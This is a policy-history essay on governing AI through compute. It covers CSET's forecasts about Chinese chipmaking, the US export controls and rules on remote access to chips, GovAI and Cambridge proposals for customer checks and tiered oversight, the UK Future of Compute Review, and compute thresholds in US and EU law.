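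Khan forecast that China would very probably fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. The main obstacle was a lack of know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work, more than a lack of money or blueprints. Khan called the analysis preliminary and admitted nobody knew how long a determined effort to acquire that know-how would take.

Khan predicted a larger effect if the three countries together denied China both EUV and immersion machines, along with advanced equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting material. Chinese factories would then "eventually" be limited to 90 nm at best. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could already produce at 14 nm, but with imported machines. At 90 nm, the full factor of 10 in the cost model would apply. These machines were already on American and international control lists, but governments often granted licences. Khan proposed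 refusing most or all of them.

Khan also set out the drawbacks of controls. The six equipment companies earned between 15 and 30 per cent of their revenue in China. They might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened when the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate. Khan left weighing these drawbacks against the benefits to a later report.

Matheny and Flynn both opposed broad controls on chips because China might respond by making its own. Both cited the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used a domestic design, and TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer by June 2016. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chipmakers gained the money and the experience. Matheny and Flynn date the US decision to 2016, but the news report that Matheny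 cites is from April 2015. That left about fourteen months, which is very little time to design and manufacture a processor and build a supercomputer around it, so the Chinese design was probably under way before the decision. The example shows that China could replace an imported chip, but it is weak evidence that the US decision led China to do so.

Flynn concluded that governments should restrict equipment first, so that buyers who later lost access to chips could not make substitutes. Until then, Flynn argued, the United States should keep selling chips, except to particular users and for particular uses, and so keep its influence as a supplier. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then in Oxford, later warned against overusing the chokepoint. Khan worked with them on *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), an eight-author review of the US government's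 tools for influencing AI.

### The controls of October 2022

The Commerce Department introduced controls on chips and equipment together. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes three parts that matter for AI:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China or Macau any chip that performed more than 600 trillion operations a second and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This covered Nvidia's A100 and H100.
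- Factories anywhere in the world needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for Chinese designers if they used American technology or software. Most foreign factories did, including TSMC's.
- Suppliers needed a licence to export certain advanced manufacturing equipment to chipmakers in China and Macau.

The first rule restricted only chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that met just one. In November 2022 it began marketing the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600 and needed no licence. A similar version of the H100, the H800, followed in March 2023. The rules also did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from cloud providers, in China or abroad.

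It is hard to establish how much of this came from CSET. In his letter, Matheny argued for equipment controls to the Commerce Department almost four years before it acted, but he opposed controls on AI chips, which were a central part of the new rules. Other advisers had also recommended equipment controls, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body whose proposals the law firm MassPoint describes.

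The rules also served a different purpose from the one CSET had proposed for the chokepoint. CSET had argued that China should remain reliant on democracies for advanced chips, which requires someone to keep selling them to China. From October 2022, the United States refused to sell China the best chips while also trying to stop it from making its own.

### Chinese chipmaking since the controls

Khan's forecast of a fall to 90 nm has not come true, but governments never fully met its condition. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet imposed controls when the American rules appeared. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* dates the Japanese controls to May 2023 and the Dutch ones to June 2023, and both covered "key" equipment, short of the near-total refusal Khan had described. In October 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export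 Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the United States added more types of equipment and extended its licence requirement to 21 other countries, but by then China had had years to buy machines.

With those machines, SMIC moved well beyond 14 nm. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a 7 nm-class process, and that Huawei shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Many of the chips made this way are defective, which SemiAnalysis attributes to an immature process, the export controls and the difficulty of making such large chips. Epoch AI, a research group, describes Huawei as stuck on 5 to 7 nm-class processes. Reaching 5 nm without EUV machines would mean that Khan underestimated what the older machines could do.

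Khan had also written in 2020 that a concerted effort could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade. By that paper's definition of "state of the art", 16 nm or below, China was making such chips in large numbers within four years. But the paper also described state-of-the-art technology as up to five years old, and by that definition the forecast still holds. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC now makes the most advanced AI chips at 3 nm. Khan's forecast about lithography runs until the end of 2029 and has held so far. ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

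China's main difficulty has been producing enough chips, a problem the CSET cost model did not measure. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI processor. Three companies outside China make most of it. Khan had not listed memory among the chokepoints in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's computing output at roughly half of one per cent of Nvidia's. By 2028 the gap in memory should narrow to 11 times, while the gap in computing per gigabyte should widen to nine times, which would still leave Huawei at about 1 per cent.

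Other estimates are higher, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of the world's AI chips at roughly 6 per cent in 2025, but Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. IFP puts Chinese production at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. On some measures, Chinese chips are catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed at which they exchange data with their memory rose by about 24 per cent a year from 2017 to 2025.

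Huawei uses its own chips in one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts its capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger's computing power to grow by 74 per cent by early 2028, while its power use and cost double. Huawei is evidently willing to pay more, as the cost model allowed, but higher spending does not quickly overcome the shortage of chips.

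It is less clear how far Chinese developers can train leading models on domestic chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, techbuzzchina sets out to examine whether that is plausible, along with remarks about Huawei's AI systems in a leaked transcript from the AI company DeepSeek.

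### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Chinese companies have not had to rely on domestic chips alone, so the years since 2022 are a poor test of what would happen if they did. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and eight times that of Horinger. Smuggling is hard to prevent because there are so many chips to track. Goodman and colleagues had thought it impossible to keep track of tens of thousands of machines, and by late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips.

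The United States has also changed its rules on legal sales. It tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, and loosened them later that year. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began deciding case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. IFP calculated that this could allow exports of at most a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. CNAS reports that in March, with the rules still uncertain and sales stalled, Nvidia moved some of its H200 production capacity at TSMC to newer chips for American customers.

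This decision reflects a problem that the CSET papers did not consider. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips and cannot keep up with demand, so a chip sold to China is one an American company cannot have. CNAS uses this to argue against exports. But the shortage also means that American developers depend on the same chokepoint, and an interruption in Taiwan would hurt them first.

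Renting chips abroad remained the largest gap in the original rules. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)) announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would pass the chips on. Sales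 to qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Inspectors in the 1990s could check where a computer was but not how it was used. Under the new rule, an exporter has to know who will use the chips as well as where they are going. To learn who will use them, the exporter depends on the data centre's operator, who can see which customers rent the machines and how much computing each uses.

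## GovAI, CLTR and Cambridge on overseeing the use of compute, to 2022

Since at least 2021, some researchers in Britain at GovAI, the University of Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had wanted cloud companies to check their customers. Their purpose was broader than keeping computing power from China. They wanted governments to know who was training large AI models, at home as well as abroad, and to attach duties to that training.

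GovAI's first texts were closer to CSET's concerns. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) judged that chips might be the hardest part of China's AI plan. None of China's ten leading chipmakers specialised in GPUs, and domestic chip production met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand. Ding thought catching up might take a long time, "if it happens at all". GovAI's research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), mentioned compute as something that states or companies might close off. Dafoe reasoned that if a close race made catastrophe more likely, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading.

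In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own systems. Three of their ten recommendations concerned hardware, and none of the three involved denying chips to anyone. They wanted security features for AI chips, which could help show what program a chip had run. They also wanted at least one AI company to measure the computing used in a single project very precisely, to see whether others could do the same, and governments to pay for more academic computing, so that university researchers could test companies' claims.

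### Why compute looked governable

Markus Anderljung of GovAI set out the broader programme in June 2021, in a few pages of *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021). The document lists projects for other researchers, and Anderljung offers many of its claims as guesses.

Anderljung called compute "a very promising node for AI governance", meaning a point in AI's development or use where someone can apply rules. Powerful systems would probably need huge amounts of compute in the near term, especially if neural networks kept improving as developers made them larger and trained them with more compute (the scaling hypothesis). Compute also seemed easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, because it takes up space and uses energy, so others can detect it, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

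Lennart Heim, a computer engineer who later joined GovAI, took up these reasons in autumn 2021 and added that a few cloud companies owned much of the hardware. Google's best AI chips, for example, were available only for rent. Heim also saw more agreement about compute than about other parts of AI governance, with people in the field wanting to restrict less cautious developers' access to it. That is still a policy of denial, but one based on developers' caution rather than their country. Heim thought tighter export restrictions on AI hardware were somewhat likely within decades, and they came a year later.

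Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) later listed four reasons for governing AI through compute: it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable, and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain. Little of this was new. Amodei and Hernandez had called compute "unusually quantifiable" in 2018, Hwang and Khan had described the concentration, and export controls had always relied on chips being excludable. The 19 authors include Anderljung, Avin, Belfield and Brundage, so the list is largely the same group restating its own case. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* also sorts the uses of compute in governance into three: seeing what developers do, directing resources to better purposes, and enforcing rules.

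### Public compute, customer checks and a sliding scale

Anderljung discussed several ways to use this leverage. One was a compute fund, which gives academics or other chosen researchers cloud computing credits or time on government machines. Supporters said academics needed it to do cutting-edge research and to scrutinise companies' work. The US Congress had already asked a task force to consider one.

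Anderljung saw two possible reasons to give researchers compute rather than money they could spend on whatever they needed most. Compute is cheaper in bulk, and universities may buy too little of it because of purchasing rules or because funders prefer to pay for graduate students. But academics are rewarded for citations, and hiring another researcher may produce more of those than an expensive training run. Companies do such runs to improve their products and attract staff. Cheap compute alone might therefore not make universities competitive.

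A second proposal was that compute providers, the companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, could adopt "Know Your Customer" checks like those of banks, track how much compute each customer had, and perhaps cap it. Anderljung was unsure which providers to start with. Cloud companies see more of what their customers do, but there are fewer chip companies, and they supply the developers with their own data centres, who may be the riskiest.

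Anderljung also considered extending export controls on chips to cloud services that use those chips, which is roughly what the United States did in November 2026. The danger was that compute governance would become too closely tied to national security, which could spoil later attempts at global rules. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on how countries could check one another's AI development, gives some sign of this. It lists many of the same advantages of compute but notes that export controls have made it contested.

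Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had a more systematic plan, which Anderljung summarised from unpublished work. Under Avin's sliding scale, the more compute an organisation could use, the more rules and checks it would face, so a small university laboratory would hardly be affected. Organisations with large amounts would have to report what they used it for. Lying would be illegal, and a regulator could make spot checks.

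Spot checks are the weak point, because a regulator visiting a data centre would have the same difficulty as the American inspectors of the 1990s, who could not tell what a computer was doing. Anderljung wrote that the value of compute for governance "depends crucially" on how easily someone can monitor who has it and what they use it for, but left open how easy that is.

### Doubts about oversight

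Anderljung listed several objections. Monitoring customers could invade their privacy, compute providers might resist, and too much regulation could slow AI development in the countries that adopted it. Customers might also move to providers with looser rules. Anderljung expected this effect to be large and cited Parler, a social network where people had organised the storming of the US Capitol. Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler in early 2021, and the network was offline for about a month before returning with another provider, SkySilk.

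The example is weaker than Anderljung thought. The document describes SkySilk as based in Russia, but it was an American company. Parler escaped one company's terms of service without leaving the United States, and an American law would have applied to both hosts. Many companies also rent out the ordinary servers that a social network needs, but few can supply thousands of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia chips abroad after 2022 is better evidence that regulatory flight is a real problem.

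Anderljung also named cases in which good compute governance would not be enough. Small amounts of compute might do a lot of harm, developers might spread their work over many untraceable machines, or governments with their own supply of compute might cause the harm. The first case has become more pressing because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The last case limits the whole approach, because a government that makes its own chips and runs its own data centres has no outside provider who could refuse it or report it.

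### The warning about the chip chokepoint

CSET had proposed that the United States preserve and use China's dependence on foreign chips. Anderljung saw benefits in preserving this dependence but wanted the United States to use it sparingly, at least at first. He thought most of its value came from making the two countries depend on each other and from letting the United States and its allies track advanced chips in China.

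Anderljung guessed that American policymakers would find it very hard to avoid overusing controls on Chinese companies. Relations with China were poor, and many in Washington believed that Chinese companies worked closely with the military. Overuse would force China to invest heavily in its own chip industry. One possible remedy was a credible promise that Chinese companies doing civilian work would not face controls. Anderljung also mentioned some evidence that restraint was possible, since the United States had allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union.

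The prediction about Washington came true within 16 months, when the controls of October 2022 applied to civilian as well as military buyers in China. How much they stimulated Chinese chipmaking is less clear. Huawei's output of AI chips has grown quickly since, but the Chinese spending plan that Hwang described dates from 2014, so the controls probably strengthened an existing effort. They also reduced the oversight that Anderljung valued most, because smugglers have supplied a large part of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips are the hardest for officials to track.

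### Compute in competition law

The market concentration that made chips a chokepoint also concerns competition authorities. Belfield and Hua (2022), in *Compute and Antitrust*, complained that competition lawyers had studied the data and online platforms of big technology companies but neglected their compute. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC could make advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61 per cent of the cloud market.

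They argued that compute is a better "unit" of regulation than talent or data. An authority cannot easily measure how much talent a company has, and if it orders a transfer of staff, the staff may quit. Making a company share its data can conflict with privacy law. Compute consists of machines, so an authority can count them and could order a company to sell some or give competitors access. The link between compute and performance is also better understood, which makes market power easier to prove.

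They give Intel 62 per cent of the GPU market and Nvidia only 20, which is misleading because the count includes the simple graphics processors built into ordinary computers, which have little to do with training AI. In Hwang's figures for 2017, which exclude those processors, Nvidia is far ahead.

Belfield and Hua saw uses for all four main branches of competition law: mergers, abuse of a dominant position, cartels and state aid. The cartel rules could affect the hardware security that Brundage and colleagues had recommended, because a badly designed agreement between chip companies on common security features could shut out new competitors. Compute governance in general is also in tension with competition policy, because regulators who want to monitor AI benefit from having few suppliers to deal with, and a successful competition policy would give them more.

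### Britain's Future of Compute Review

In 2022 the British government asked for evidence on the country's computing needs over the next decade. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded for GovAI in *Future of Compute Review*. Researchers from CLTR and Cambridge made a second submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), with Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of the AI company Anthropic.

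Heim and Anderljung applied the sliding scale to publicly funded compute. They argued that a model's performance tends to rise with the compute used to train it, and that a more capable model can do more good and more harm, so compute is a usable, if indirect, measure of how much care a project needs. They thought data could not serve the same purpose because there was no agreed measure of its quality. If Britain set up a compute fund, it would have to ration access anyway, and it could demand more evidence of responsible practice from projects that asked for more compute. They expected compute to help determine the regulatory burden on AI systems generally over the coming decades.

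They also wanted to let outsiders use finished models through an online interface (an API) while the models stayed on their owners' computers, so that the owners could watch for misuse. They cited scientists who had reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system, which then proposed molecules predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Researchers could also use such an interface to examine models they could not afford to train or even run. BLOOM, an openly available language model, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a suitable machine cost at least $199,000.

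In their submission, Whittlestone and colleagues also asked for more compute for academics, especially those working on AI safety and beneficial uses. They went further on companies, recommending second that the government consider how to monitor and govern compute in AI development as a whole, with tiers of oversight based on the amount used. Employees of a company likely to reach the top tier helped write the submission.

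Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president at Google, chaired the panel that wrote the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (March 2023). Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine among the top 25. The panel called for an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 of the best AI chips by the summer. By comparison, French researchers had used 384 chips for four months to train BLOOM. The panel argued for urgency partly because training compute was "currently" doubling every three to four months, but it cited a 2018 OpenAI analysis for that figure, and another passage in the review gives six months.

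The panel devoted one paragraph to oversight. It observed that compute-intensive AI poses new risks and suggested that the government could support research into ways of monitoring how people use compute to train advanced systems, but it made no recommendation based on this. Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry of OpenAI called the review a missed opportunity in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023).

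| | GovAI, 2022 | CLTR, Cambridge and Anthropic, 2022 | Review, 2023 | Joint reply, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for academics | Compare with giving money | Increase it | At least 3,000 AI chips | Welcomed |
| Outside access to trained models | Yes | Yes | Suggested in the text only | Yes |
| Conditions on large public allocations | Extra review | Tiers of oversight | Ethics and safety oversight suggested | Extra requirements |
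| Oversight of companies' training | Expected to depend on compute in time | Monitoring in tiers | Research into methods suggested | Reporting, perhaps licences |

Of the four replies, the joint one was the most specific about what companies should do. Under its proposal, developers would report training runs above a very high threshold, at first in a voluntary trial, and might later need a licence. Cloud companies would check the few customers who used very large amounts of compute. The five signatories argued that this would leave nearly all other AI work unaffected. They could also cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had just written that major governments should have insight into the largest training runs.

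The government acted on the request for machines by committing £900 million to more computing capacity for research and AI, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. Researchers have since used the Isambard supercomputer for AI, including a model that, according to the UK Government, sifted 68 million chemical combinations in search of cleaner industrial reactions.

### Compute thresholds in law

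A compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a legal duty applies, first became a tool of AI oversight in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. The European Union and two American states later passed their own laws.

| Measure | Training compute | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
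|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
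| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

All four contain a reporting requirement similar to the one proposed in the joint reply, though this does not establish that the reply influenced them. They use a single step where Avin proposed a scale. The laws also attach the duty to the model a company has trained, while Avin would have attached it to the compute an organisation could use. The American order came closer to Avin's idea by also requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report them. The two state laws also take developers' size into account, reserving their heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

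Customer checks have made less progress. The same order directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The remote-access rule of November 2026 serves CSET's purpose of keeping computing power from a rival, but it gives the American government no information about what American developers are training.

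*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter. It argues that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, so crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should decide which precautions a model needs. In 2022, Heim and Anderljung had expected compute to play a larger role, thinking it might become a particularly important factor in the burden of regulation itself.

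Even as a filter, a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses many models, including, according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold still falls under the Californian law, but its smaller models do not count as frontier models. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators revise the numbers as the technology changes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definition of a frontier model.
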